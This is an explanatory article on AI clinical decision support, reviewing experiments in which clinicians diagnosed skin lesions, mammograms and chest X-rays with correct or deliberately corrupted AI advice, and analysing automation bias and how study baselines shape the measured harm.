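# AI advice to clinicians: testing what correct and corrupted suggestions do to diagnostic accuracy and to patients

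## What AI decision support is and what has to be tested

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors, nurses and other clinicians information or advice for making decisions about patients. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists examples ranging from computerized alerts and help with diagnosis to documentation templates. AI decision support is the kind in which a program that has learned from many past cases offers a diagnosis, a probability or a treatment for the current patient. That output is the AI advice, and the clinician still makes the final decision.

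In 1970 the physician William B. Schwartz predicted a computer that would alert doctors to the most probable diagnoses and suggest the safest course of action. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) quotes his prediction and remarks on how long it went unfulfilled. Programs now do roughly what he described. Clinicians who see a program's advice usually become more accurate when the advice is right and less accurate when it is wrong. The case for using a given tool therefore depends on what clinicians do with its advice, which the tool's own test score does not measure.

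### From a photograph to a decision

When a patient has a dark patch on the shoulder, a clinician can photograph it through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that shows structures below the skin's surface, and send the photograph to an image classifier. Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020) built a fairly simple classifier, now old, for *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. The software crops the photograph and shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels. A 34-layer neural network, which the researchers trained on a public collection of images with known diagnoses, then computes a raw score for each of seven diagnoses. The researchers counted three of these as malignant: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and a category that joins actinic keratosis (a kind of sun damage) with carcinoma still confined to the top layer of the skin. The other four are moles, benign keratoses,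 dermatofibromas and vascular lesions. Finally, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, by dividing e^z for each score z by the sum of e^z over all seven diagnoses.

The seven probabilities add up to 100% whatever is in the picture. A photograph of a scar still gets seven probabilities, even though a scar belongs to none of the seven categories.

For the patch on the shoulder, suppose the screen shows a 62% probability of melanoma, 27% for a mole, and 11% spread over other diagnoses. Melanoma is the top answer, the diagnosis with the highest probability. The clinician had thought the patch was a mole and now has to choose between cutting it out, watching it for a few months and leaving it alone. The top answer alone doesn't determine that choice. If the first two probabilities were swapped, the top answer would be a mole, but a 27% chance of melanoma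 would probably still be reason enough to cut the patch out.

A risk alert comes from a program that repeatedly computes a score from entries in the patient's record during a hospital stay and shows a warning when the score passes a threshold. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have installed, does this for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and reports an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. That figure is the chance that a randomly picked patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly picked patient without it; guessing would give 0.5. Even so, most of the alerts were false, because few patients develop sepsis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction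 Model of Sepsis* (2026), 14.5% of the patients whom the model flagged developed sepsis. When each prediction was counted separately, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

Language models learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next, and they answer a clinician's question in prose. In 2023 Schwartz and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a treatment plan for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The plan was fluent and well organized but contained two dangerous recommendations. One was to start HIV drugs within two weeks, which a randomized trial had found to raise mortality. Schwartz and colleagues call this kind of confident falsehood confabulation. Today's models are far stronger, but written advice may still be hard to check. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez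 (2026) hypothesizes that a clinician can check a mark on an image by looking at the spot, whereas checking a written conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it alone. This seems plausible.

US law treats these kinds of software differently. Under the FDA guidance, a program that analyzes medical images, including dermatology images, remains a regulated device. Some other programs are not regulated if they meet certain conditions, one of which is that their makers intend clinicians to be able to review the basis for a recommendation and not rely primarily on it. Because this condition concerns only what makers intend, experiments are needed to find out what clinicians actually do when they see a recommendation.

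### Scoring the answers

To measure diagnostic accuracy, researchers need a reference diagnosis that they treat as true. Tschandl and colleagues tested their classifier on 1,511 images. The reference diagnosis came from examination of the removed tissue in 786 cases, more than a year and a half of follow-up images without change in 458, agreement among experts in 260 and a special microscope in seven. The researchers excluded controversial cases with ambiguous tissue reports. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had two ear specialists label each image independently, kept only the images on which the two agreed, and did not record how many they discarded. Excluding disputed cases makes the reference diagnosis more reliable, but it also makes the test easier and removes the cases where clinicians would presumably most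 like advice.

Accuracy is the share of all cases that someone, or some program, gets right. It mixes two kinds of error that matter very differently to the patient with the dark patch, so researchers also report:

- sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of patients with the disease whom the test flags;
- specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives), the share of patients without the disease whom the test clears.

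A skin tool used in England scored very differently on different measures of accuracy. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first three months of the tool, DERM, at one hospital department from November 2024. Its sensitivity for cancer was 95.3% and its specificity 21%, so it flagged about 95 of every 100 cancers and about 79 of every 100 harmless lesions. It named the exact diagnosis in 28.6% of cases. These low figures are partly deliberate. The researchers explain that a lesion with a 95% probability of being a mole and a 5% probability of being a melanoma may be labelled "melanoma", because a missed melanoma does more harm than a needless appointment. The figures also come only from biopsied lesions, which leaves out the harmless ones that nobody found suspicious enough to cut, so specificity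 across all patients may well be higher.

The dermatologists in that department named the exact diagnosis in 61.6% of cases. The AI's label was already in the record when they saw the patient, so this figure does not measure their accuracy without AI advice, which cannot be determined from the study.

Measuring unaided accuracy properly usually takes a reader study, in which clinicians judge stored cases, often first without AI advice and then with it. A written case description used in place of a patient is called a vignette. Other researchers use actors or simulated visits. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians gave a correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without the AI and in 75% with it. This is a rise of ten percentage points (75 minus 65), or about 15% relative to the accuracy without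 AI.

### Two ways to go wrong with a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough against other evidence. It can lead a clinician to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because no advice came (an error of omission).

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested both correct and incorrect alerts in one experiment. Each of 120 medical students in their last two years of study worked through nine vignettes on a simulated prescribing system. Every vignette contained one prescribing error, such as a drug that the patient's condition ruled out. In a third of the vignettes the system had no alerts, and the students knew this. In another third the alerts were correct. In the remaining third the system gave no alert for the error and a false alert for a safe drug.

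Without alerts, students missed the real error in 49.1% of vignettes. When the alerts were on but gave no warning, they missed it in 77.8%. False alarms had a larger effect: students withheld a safe drug in 64.3% of vignettes, against 7.4% with no alerts. (The paper prints the first difference as "28.7%", but it is 28.7 percentage points, a relative increase of more than half.) The researchers had warned everyone that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and a standard drug reference was available on the same screen. These were students using simple alerts almost a decade ago, and they missed about half of the errors even without alerts, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to experienced doctors. Sánchez describes an experiment that found a similar omission effect among specialists. Ten breast-screening readers judged 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts, and their median sensitivity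 for the cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them.

A clinician using the skin classifier commits an error of commission by removing a harmless mole because the classifier ranked melanoma first. Leaving a melanoma in place because the classifier ranked "mole" first is also an error of commission, since wrong advice can be advice to do nothing. Errors of omission are harder to picture with a tool that always returns seven probabilities. An example would be missing a second lesion on the patient's back because nobody photographed it and the classifier never gave an answer for it.

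### Why the AI's accuracy is not the clinician's

Doctors who use a tool advertised as 87.5% accurate will not necessarily reach that accuracy themselves, as a small table shows. Its counts come from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), in which 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer of a language model named CORA with passages from its sources, and could change their answers.

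| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%) and the unaided physicians in 521 (70.8%). Its advice could change the result only where one was right and the other wrong. CORA alone was right in 171 decisions, and the physicians alone were right in 48. With the same AI accuracy, physicians could have made 692 correct decisions (94.0%) by always siding with whoever was right, or 473 (64.3%), fewer than they made unaided, by always siding with whoever was wrong.

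The real physicians reached 82.6% accuracy. They switched to the right answer in 110 of the 171 rescuable decisions, so their acceptance of correct advice was 64.3%. They kept their own right answer in 31 of the 48 decisions where CORA was wrong, so their resistance to wrong advice was 64.6%. They made 23 harmful reversals, changes from a right answer to a wrong one. Seventeen followed wrong advice, and the other six happened even though CORA had agreed with the physician's first answer. Subtracting the 23 losses from the 110 gains leaves a net gain of 87 correct decisions, or 11.8 percentage points.

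The totals in the table's margins do not determine the counts in its cells, either. If CORA still made 92 errors and the physicians 215, but all of CORA's errors fell on questions the physicians also got wrong, following its advice could never turn a right answer into a wrong one, and choosing perfectly between the two answers would bring the physicians to 87.5% at most. If all 92 errors fell on questions the physicians had right, perfect choosing would give 100% and the worst choosing 58.3%. A tool that fails on the same cases as its users therefore offers less potential benefit, and less risk, than an equally accurate tool that fails on different cases.

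The effect of AI advice depends partly on how often clinicians follow it. Yi and colleagues tested an ear-disease classifier that got the main diagnosis right for 95 of 100 images. Its advice raised the accuracy of junior residents from 54.4% to 86.6% and that of senior residents from 65.0% to 93.8%. Professors of otology were better on their own, at 78.7%, but reached only 89.7% with the AI. The senior residents, who finished ahead of them, also deferred to the AI more. When it disagreed with their first diagnosis, they took its answer 84.0% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the professors. Deferring this often helps when the AI is seldom wrong, but it wouldn't help with a worse one. The study had only three professors, and everyone did the assisted reading three months after the unassisted one, so some of the improvement may be due to learning.

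Few studies have measured how accurately clinicians diagnose melanoma in the clinic when they use AI. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) found 11 prospective studies that met its criteria. Nine reported how well dermatologists performed alone, five reported how well the AI performed alone, and one reported the sensitivity and specificity of dermatologists using the AI.

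Even a good measurement of how accurately clinicians diagnose with AI advice doesn't show whether patients benefit. If the clinician with the classifier recognizes the dark patch as a melanoma, the patient benefits if removing it now prevents harm that a later diagnosis would not have prevented. Higher detection rates don't establish this benefit. Sánchez notes that two randomized trials of AI in colonoscopy found more precancerous growths, but neither measured how many people later developed bowel cancer or died of it, which requires trials that follow patients.

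### The order of the questions

Tschandl and colleagues concluded that regulators should have such systems tested under real conditions with the intended users, not as stand-alone devices. A hospital or researcher can begin with the questions that stored cases can answer. The first is how clinicians' answers change when the advice is right and when researchers have deliberately made it wrong. Each test has to specify whether the comparison is with no advice or with correct advice on the same cases. The next question is whether the gains outweigh the losses at the tool's actual error rate, given that a missed melanoma and a needless excision are not equally bad. An average can hide a group of clinicians whose answers mostly get worse, so researchers also have to look for such a group and test whether a different display, or asking for the clinician's own answer first, protects them. They can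 also test whether the clinician with the tool does better than the tool alone. They then need to check whether the stored cases resemble the hospital's own patients. If they do, a trial can test whether patients fare any better. A hospital that adopts the tool has to keep checking it, because the software, the patients and the clinicians' habits will all change.

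## The skin cancer experiment that corrupted the AI's top answer

Tschandl and colleagues originally wanted to compare ways of showing an AI's output to clinicians. In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, their account of the work, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler credit the journal's reviewers and editor with pushing them to go beyond that comparison and test several clinical scenarios and a "rogue" AI. The published paper reports an experiment in which 302 people diagnosed skin images with four kinds of support. In a follow-up, 155 people saw one kind of support that the researchers had deliberately made wrong for some images.

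### Diagnose, look at the advice, diagnose again

The classifier chose among seven diagnoses and got 80.3% of the test images right. Most of those images showed moles (809 of the 1,412 that raters eventually saw), but the researchers showed raters equal numbers of each diagnosis. The classifier's accuracy averaged across the seven diagnoses, 77.7%, is therefore a better guide here.

The researchers recruited raters through the mailing lists and social media posts of the International Society of Dermoscopy. The raters played on DermaChallenge, a website that turns skin diagnosis into a game. They came from 41 countries, and 169 were board-certified dermatologists, 77 were dermatology residents and 38 were general practitioners. The other 18 included seven nurse practitioners and four people from outside medicine, according to *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a review of such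 experiments by Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024). Raters stated their level of experience, then took screening tests to check whether their skills matched it.

Each test had 28 images, four for each of seven diagnoses. For each image, the rater picked a diagnosis, saw one kind of support, and picked again. The researchers randomized the support so that all four kinds appeared evenly across the diagnoses. They excluded tests with fewer right answers than guessing would give (one in seven, or four per test) and counted at most five tests per person, which left 512 tests and 13,428 ratings.

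Each rater judged the same image twice, so neither the rater's skill nor the image's difficulty can explain a change between the two answers. A second look might explain it, since people sometimes correct themselves when asked again. But two of the four displays did not improve accuracy, so being asked twice was evidently not enough to improve it.

| Support | Average answering time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
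| None (first answer) | 5.6 seconds | 63.6% |
| AI's probabilities for the seven diagnoses | 4.6 seconds | 77.0% |
| AI's probability that the lesion is malignant | 5.2 seconds | no improvement |
| Similar images that the AI retrieved | 16.5 seconds | no improvement |
| Earlier human votes for the seven diagnoses | 4.5 seconds | improvement |

The gain from the seven AI probabilities has a 95% confidence interval of 11.5 to 15.2 percentage points. The same neural network produced all three AI displays, so the differences between them cannot be due to one AI being more accurate than another.

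### Why two of the displays did not help

Suppose the screen shows an 84% probability of malignancy for a lesion that the rater thought was a basal cell carcinoma. That probability is equally consistent with melanoma. Three of the seven possible diagnoses are malignant and four are benign, so even a malignancy probability that was always right would leave three or four candidates.

Raters did use the malignancy probability. On average, they switched between a benign and a malignant diagnosis at a cut-off below 25%, although nobody had told them to be cautious. That is sensible for patients, because this cut-off was closer than 50% to the one that maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity. But in an experiment that counts only exact diagnoses, changing a probable mole to a melanoma can easily make a right answer wrong.

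Tschandl and colleagues conclude that the display should fit the task, and that a malignancy probability may suit a simple choice such as whether to take a biopsy. The pooled evidence is compatible with this. Krakowski and colleagues pooled five studies in which clinicians only had to call a lesion benign or malignant. AI advice raised sensitivity from 73.0% to 84.2%, while specificity barely changed (78.4% without advice, 79.6% with it). Those studies used different classifiers and different clinicians, so they don't isolate the effect of the display. Of the 12 studies in the review, only the 2020 experiment examined how different displays affect clinicians' accuracy.

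To display similar images, the software summarized each picture as a list of numbers from inside the neural network and looked for training images with nearly the same list. It then showed the four closest matches for every diagnosis, 28 small pictures in total. Because every diagnosis got four pictures, raters couldn't tell which one the AI favoured by counting them. They had to compare the lesion with the examples and work out an answer, which took about three times as long as answering without support. Raters enlarged fewer of the pictures as the game went on. *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team* attributes this to the laziness of human minds, but it is also fairly reasonable to ignore a display that isn't helping. A better layout might have worked, as the 2020 paper acknowledges.

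The fourth display looked like the first, but it showed people's votes from an earlier study with 511 raters instead of AI predictions. It also improved accuracy, so the benefit apparently came from seeing a percentage for each of the seven diagnoses, whether a neural network or a crowd produced it.

### Who gained, and on which images

Less experienced raters changed their answers more often and gained more. The least experienced group changed 26.0% of its first diagnoses, compared with 14.7% for the experts. But experience only weakly predicted a rater's net gain. The correlation was −0.18, so experience accounts for only about 3% of the variation in gains.

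Confidence, or something related to it, also mattered. The researchers did not ask raters how sure they were, but counted an answer as confident if it was faster than the rater's own average. Experts gained 13.4 points on their slow answers, about as much as the average rater gained overall, but nothing on their fast answers (a change of −0.7 points, with a confidence interval from −6.8 to 5.4). When the AI's top answer contradicted an expert's first diagnosis, the expert changed it in 29.8% of fast cases and 53.9% of slow ones. The least experienced raters tended to accept contradicting advice even when they had answered fast.

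Tschandl and colleagues go further than their data when they infer that highly confident experts should ignore the advice or not use it at all. Only 15 raters had more than ten years of experience, and a fast answer may indicate an easy image as much as a confident expert. The first answer on an easy image is usually right, so advice can improve little. Experts who are quick and wrong need advice most, but the experiment probably contains too few such cases to show how advice affects them.

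A newer AI also helped weaker clinicians more. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested PanDerm, a model first trained on more than two million skin images, on the same website with the same pool of test images and seven-way display. With its advice, 41 clinicians improved their accuracy from 69% to 80%. Yan and colleagues grouped the clinicians by their scores on introductory levels of the game rather than by years of experience, and found gains of 17 points for the least skilled, 12 for the middle group and 6 for the most skilled. PanDerm's average hit rate on these seven diagnoses was 80.4%, not far above the 77.7% of the simple 2020 network, so one would expect gains of a similar size. The clinicians saw the model's unaltered probabilities, so this experiment measured the benefit of advice but not the damage from corrupted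 advice.

In the 2020 experiment, the gain also varied by disease and was largest, at 31.5 points, for the category of actinic keratosis and early carcinoma. This may be because the network relied unusually heavily on the skin around the lesion for this diagnosis, as heat maps of its activity indicated. That skin typically has long-standing sun damage, but people tend to look only at the lesion.

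The researchers then checked whether people could learn the same clue. They gave medical students a half-hour introduction, tested them on 25 images, told them about the sun damage and repeated the test. Among the 189 students in the analysis, correct diagnoses of this category rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, so the students gained some of the AI's benefit without using it. Taking the test a second time can explain little of this improvement, because accuracy on the other 19 images, taken together, barely changed. The six images in this category account for about 3.6 of the 3.9 points by which overall accuracy rose.

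### Switching the probabilities

The follow-up ran for five weeks in January and February 2020 and used only the seven AI probabilities. Of its 155 raters, 65 had less than a year of experience and 14 had more than ten. One round consisted of 17 images:

- seven images, one for each diagnosis, with the classifier's own probabilities;
- two images with corrupted probabilities;
- eight photographs that patients had taken themselves for a telemedicine study, which served a separate purpose.

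The raters did not know which image came from which source. As before, they diagnosed each image first and then saw the advice.

To corrupt the AI's advice on an image where its top answer was correct, the researchers switched the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came out on top. For the patch on the shoulder, the AI gave 62% for melanoma, 27% for a mole and 1% for a vascular lesion. If the random draw picked "vascular lesion", the screen would show 62% for a vascular lesion, 27% for a mole and 1% for melanoma. The image, the top probability and the 100% total would stay the same. If the AI's top answer was already wrong, the researchers didn't switch anything, so some of the wrong advice may have been the AI's own.

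The experiment measured how much each rater's accuracy changed after seeing the AI's advice. The median rater gained 9.5 points with the classifier's own probabilities and lost 6.3 points with corrupted ones. Raters at every level of experience were susceptible to the corrupted advice. Because the baseline was each rater's own first answers, the loss means that these clinicians would have done better with no AI at all.

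The classifier's own probabilities were wrong for roughly one diagnosis in five, so the two medians don't quite compare right advice with wrong advice. Advice that was always right would presumably have produced a gain larger than 9.5 points.

The accuracy figure also counts every wrong diagnosis equally, whether or not it would harm the patient. If all six wrong diagnoses are equally likely, the corrupted advice for a melanoma is another malignant diagnosis a third of the time, and a clinician who believed it would still treat the lesion. For a mole, the corrupted advice is a malignant diagnosis half the time, and following it could lead to a needless operation.

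### How often the raters held firm

Wrong advice can do damage only where the clinician was right to begin with. The largest possible loss is therefore the share of images that the raters first got right. If that share was about the same as in the main experiment, 63.6%, the raters had some 64 right answers to lose per hundred corrupted images, and on balance they lost about six. That is a tenth of the maximum. The resistance to wrong advice follows from

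resistance = 1 − (net loss + lucky gains) / unaided accuracy

where lucky gains are the images on which a rater moved from a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI's top answer was wrong, for instance by choosing the second diagnosis on the list. With no lucky gains, resistance is 1 − 6.3/63.6, or 90%. With three per hundred images, it is 85%.

Resistance could be lower still, because 6.3 points is the median rater's loss. Someone who played a single round saw two corrupted images, so their accuracy could change only by 0, 50 or 100 points. The median could be 6.3 only because some people played several rounds. If many raters lost nothing and a minority lost a lot, the average loss was larger than the median. An average loss of 12.7 points would mean resistance was 80%.

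*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found the same figure in a reanalysis of ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. Two of the datasets come from clinicians judging skin images and two from doctors judging growths in the bowel; the rest cover topics such as fake videos and hotel reviews. People kept a correct first answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, but switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one only 34% of the time. The skin raters also seem to have been reluctant to change their answers in either direction. Their median gain of 9.5 points was about a quarter of the roughly 36 points available, though some of those were out of reach because the classifier was wrong.

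Other clinicians have resisted wrong AI advice less often. In the experiment with the language model CORA, resistance was 64.6%. At that rate, the skin raters would have lost about 22 points. In radiography, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a loss closer to that of the skin raters. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong and rose by 13.4 when it was right. Students in that study lost 9.6 points.

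The skin raters' firmness is a little surprising, because experts in the main experiment gave up between 30% and 54% of the diagnoses that the AI's top answer contradicted. If the raters had given up their right answers at those rates, the corrupted advice would have lowered their accuracy by between 19 and 34 points. They should also have found the probabilities on the corrupted screens persuasive. In the main experiment, raters changed their minds more often when the AI gave its top answer a much higher probability than it gave their diagnosis, and they usually stuck to a contradicted diagnosis only if the AI ranked it second or third. Random switching puts the right diagnosis in second or third place only a third of the time.

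Part of the gap probably exists because a clinician who disagrees with the AI in an ordinary case is often wrong and may partly suspect it. The rest suggests that raters looked at the lesion again and rejected many of the planted diagnoses because the diagnoses did not fit what they saw.

### Planted errors and natural ones

A random wrong diagnosis is often implausible. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), which compares doctors and neural networks on skin images, found both consistently good at recognizing vascular lesions. A dermatologist can therefore easily dismiss "vascular lesion, 62%" next to a photograph of a brown patch, while "mole, 62%" would be much harder to dismiss.

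The timing of the errors was also artificial. Tschandl and colleagues meant the corrupted advice to represent an AI given images unlike those it was trained on or, less probably, a deliberate attack. If a hospital buys a new camera whose images the classifier can't interpret reliably, the errors may come in long runs. Clinicians might notice within a morning and stop using the tool, or they might keep trusting it because it had been reliable for a year. A round of 17 images with only two corrupted can't show which of these would happen.

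Every rater had also chosen a diagnosis before seeing the AI's wrong one. A clinician who reads "mole, 62%" in the record before examining the patient has not yet formed a diagnosis, and might be easier to mislead.

These features of the design mostly suggest that the experiment understates the damage a bad tool could do. It could also overstate the damage, because the researchers corrupted advice on images that the classifier had got right, and many of those are easy for people too. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* reports that doctors are less accurate, and agree less with one another, on images that neural networks misclassify. So on images that a classifier gets wrong by itself, clinicians have fewer right answers to lose, though they are probably less sure of those answers.

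Accuracy could fall by less or more than it did in the 2020 experiment. Suppose clinicians get only 40% of such images right at first. If they keep 90% of those correct answers, accuracy falls by 4 percentage points. If they keep 70%, it falls by 12, nearly twice the drop in the 2020 experiment. To measure the actual effect, researchers would have to show clinicians a real classifier's mistakes on the images where it makes them.

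## Choosing the comparison: planted errors in mammograms and chest X-rays

In the skin experiment, the median rater was 6.3 points less accurate with corrupted advice than with no advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same radiologists were 37 to 60 points less accurate when they saw a wrong suggestion than when they saw a right one. Because the mammography baseline was right advice rather than no advice, the two results don't show that wrong advice does six to ten times as much damage in mammography.

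### Twelve wrong suggestions among forty

Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms and gave every one a category on the BI-RADS scale, which breast radiologists use to summarize what they see. Category 2 means a harmless finding, 3 a probably harmless one, 4 a suspicious one and 5 one that is very likely cancer. The category largely determines whether a woman goes home, comes back in six months or has a biopsy, though it isn't a diagnosis.

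The researchers simulated the category suggestions, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
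| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| 5 very experienced | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Of the 27 readers, 22 belonged to groups that averaged about a year of experience or less. The inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a median of two out of ten, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

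Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not measure how well these radiologists read mammograms without AI suggestions. The Radiological Society of North America's press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), says accuracy "fell" from about 80% to the lower figures, which suggests that wrong advice reduced it from a baseline. But the release also explains that the higher figures are for mammograms on which the AI suggested the correct category.

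### What the 60 points are made of

Write R for accuracy with right advice, N for accuracy with no advice and W for accuracy with wrong advice. Then

R − W = (R − N) + (N − W)

The difference in accuracy between readers given right advice and readers given wrong advice is the gain from right advice plus the loss from wrong advice. For the inexperienced readers, it was 59.9 points. If they would have got 70% of the mammograms right on their own, right advice raised their accuracy by about 10 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 50. If they would have got only 40% right, the gain was about 40 points and the loss about 20. A hospital would presumably judge these two tools quite differently, but the experiment doesn't show which one the readers had.

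Adding the median rater's gain of 9.5 points to the loss of 6.3 puts the skin result in roughly the same form, a difference of about 16 points. The figure is approximate because medians don't strictly add up and some of the classifier's own advice was wrong. The mammography differences are still two to four times as large, so the choice of comparison explains only part of the contrast. A wrong BI-RADS category is also easier to believe than a random skin diagnosis, since the category next to the right one is often defensible.

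A sister experiment, by a team that also included Dratsch, gives some idea of N, the accuracy without advice. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists rated both breasts in 15 mammograms. They had to press a button to see the AI's suggestions, and eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong. Radiologists were correct 78% of the time when they looked at a right suggestion, 28% when they looked at a wrong one, and 61% when they didn't look. At face value, the 50-point difference between right and wrong suggestions consists of a 17-point gain and a 33-point loss relative to not looking.

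The radiologists chose when to look at the AI's suggestion, and someone who skips it is probably surer than usual. Correct answers given without looking took 63 seconds on average, compared with 79 seconds for all decisions. If the radiologists had been forced to work without the AI every time, their accuracy might have been below 61%, and the loss from wrong advice might have been smaller than 33 points.

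Comparing right and wrong advice is also problematic if the two come with different images. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the others, readers would have done worse on them even without AI advice.

### Wrong advice against no advice

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, measured the loss directly. Their radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, a sham AI labelled each image "normal" or "abnormal" and was wrong on the same 12 images every time. The researchers analysed five readers' results and excluded a sixth reader, who had partly guessed the purpose of the experiment.

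On the four cancers that the sham AI called normal, readers missed 2.7% unaided and between 20.7% and 33.0% with the AI, depending on how the researchers presented its results. On the eight cancer-free images that it called abnormal, the false alarm rate rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%. Weighted by the number of images of each kind, accuracy across all 12 fell from about 65% without advice to between 32% and 39% with wrong advice. This loss of 25 to 33 points can be compared with the skin raters' loss of 6.3.

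So wrong advice probably did more damage here than in the skin experiment. One reason may be that the question had only two possible answers, so the wrong one was never as absurd as "vascular lesion" for a brown patch. The estimates are imprecise because five readers judging four images gave only 20 readings per session. For the unaided miss rate of 2.7%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 16.0%. The session without AI always came first, but practice with the images is unlikely to explain the increase in errors, since it should have reduced them in later sessions.

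The older way to get a no-advice baseline is to use separate groups of readers. Bernstein and colleagues cite a mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues that did this with computer-aided detection, the forerunner of today's AI. On cancers the software missed, readers without it were right 46% of the time and readers with it 21%. With separate groups, nobody has to read the same case twice, but one group may contain better radiologists.

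A no-advice baseline can also show that wrong advice did no harm. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment in which a commercial AI's prompts led ten screening readers to overlook more of the cancers that the AI had missed. The readers also saw 14 cancer-free mammograms on which the AI had marked a suspicious area, and their specificity on these rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, with three false prompts. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on it unaided, and two did so with the prompts.

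The false prompts may have helped because readers looked at the marked spots, dismissed them, and worried less about the rest of the breast. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, since everyone read without the AI first and with it six weeks later. Readers with the AI were still right on only 39% of these mammograms. Anyone who had compared that figure with their performance on correctly marked images would probably have blamed the AI for mistakes that the readers were making anyway.

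The apparent effect of experience can also depend on which of the two baselines is used. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists judged brain scans with and without commercial software. Where the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the three inexperienced readers were certain of its absence in 63.3% of readings without the software and 23.3% with it. For the three very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% in both conditions. Three readers per group is a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that the 36.8-point difference among Dratsch's very experienced radiologists is harm. A reader who benefits from correct advice and ignores wrong advice would also do better with the former than the latter.

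### The same advice under two labels

All of these experiments presented the advice as a machine's. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether that label matters by asking 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from a chest X-ray, a short history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had produced all the advice, but some physicians read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the others read that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. Both were described as performing on par with experts.

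For each physician, the researchers randomly chose two of the eight suggestions to be wrong. Each X-ray came with correct advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, so hard cases can't explain the difference. There was no group without advice.

Radiologists were 40.1 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians were 37.5 points more accurate. The paper reports these differences as percentages, but they fit its other figures only as percentage points. About 28% of the radiologists rejected both wrong suggestions, another 28% rejected neither, and the rest rejected one. Together, these results imply that radiologists were about 50% accurate with wrong advice and 90% accurate with right advice. The corresponding figures for the other physicians are about 38% and 75%.

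The scoring inflates the lower figures, because Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong suggestion as a correct answer, even if the physician replaced it with another wrong diagnosis.

Labeling the advice as coming from an AI or a human had no detectable effect on accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as AI advice, but they followed it about as often. Asking doctors whether they trust a tool is therefore a poor way to find out whether it can mislead them. A moderate effect of the label remains possible. Based on the paper's estimate and standard error, the odds that a radiologist was right could be anywhere from slightly lower to about twice as high when the advice was labeled as human.

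Much of the problem, then, seems to come from receiving someone else's diagnosis, whether or not it comes from a machine. The skin experiment also suggests this, since percentages from a crowd of people improved accuracy, as did the AI's. "Automation bias", a term whose scope researchers dispute, is perhaps too narrow a name for what Gaube and colleagues observed.

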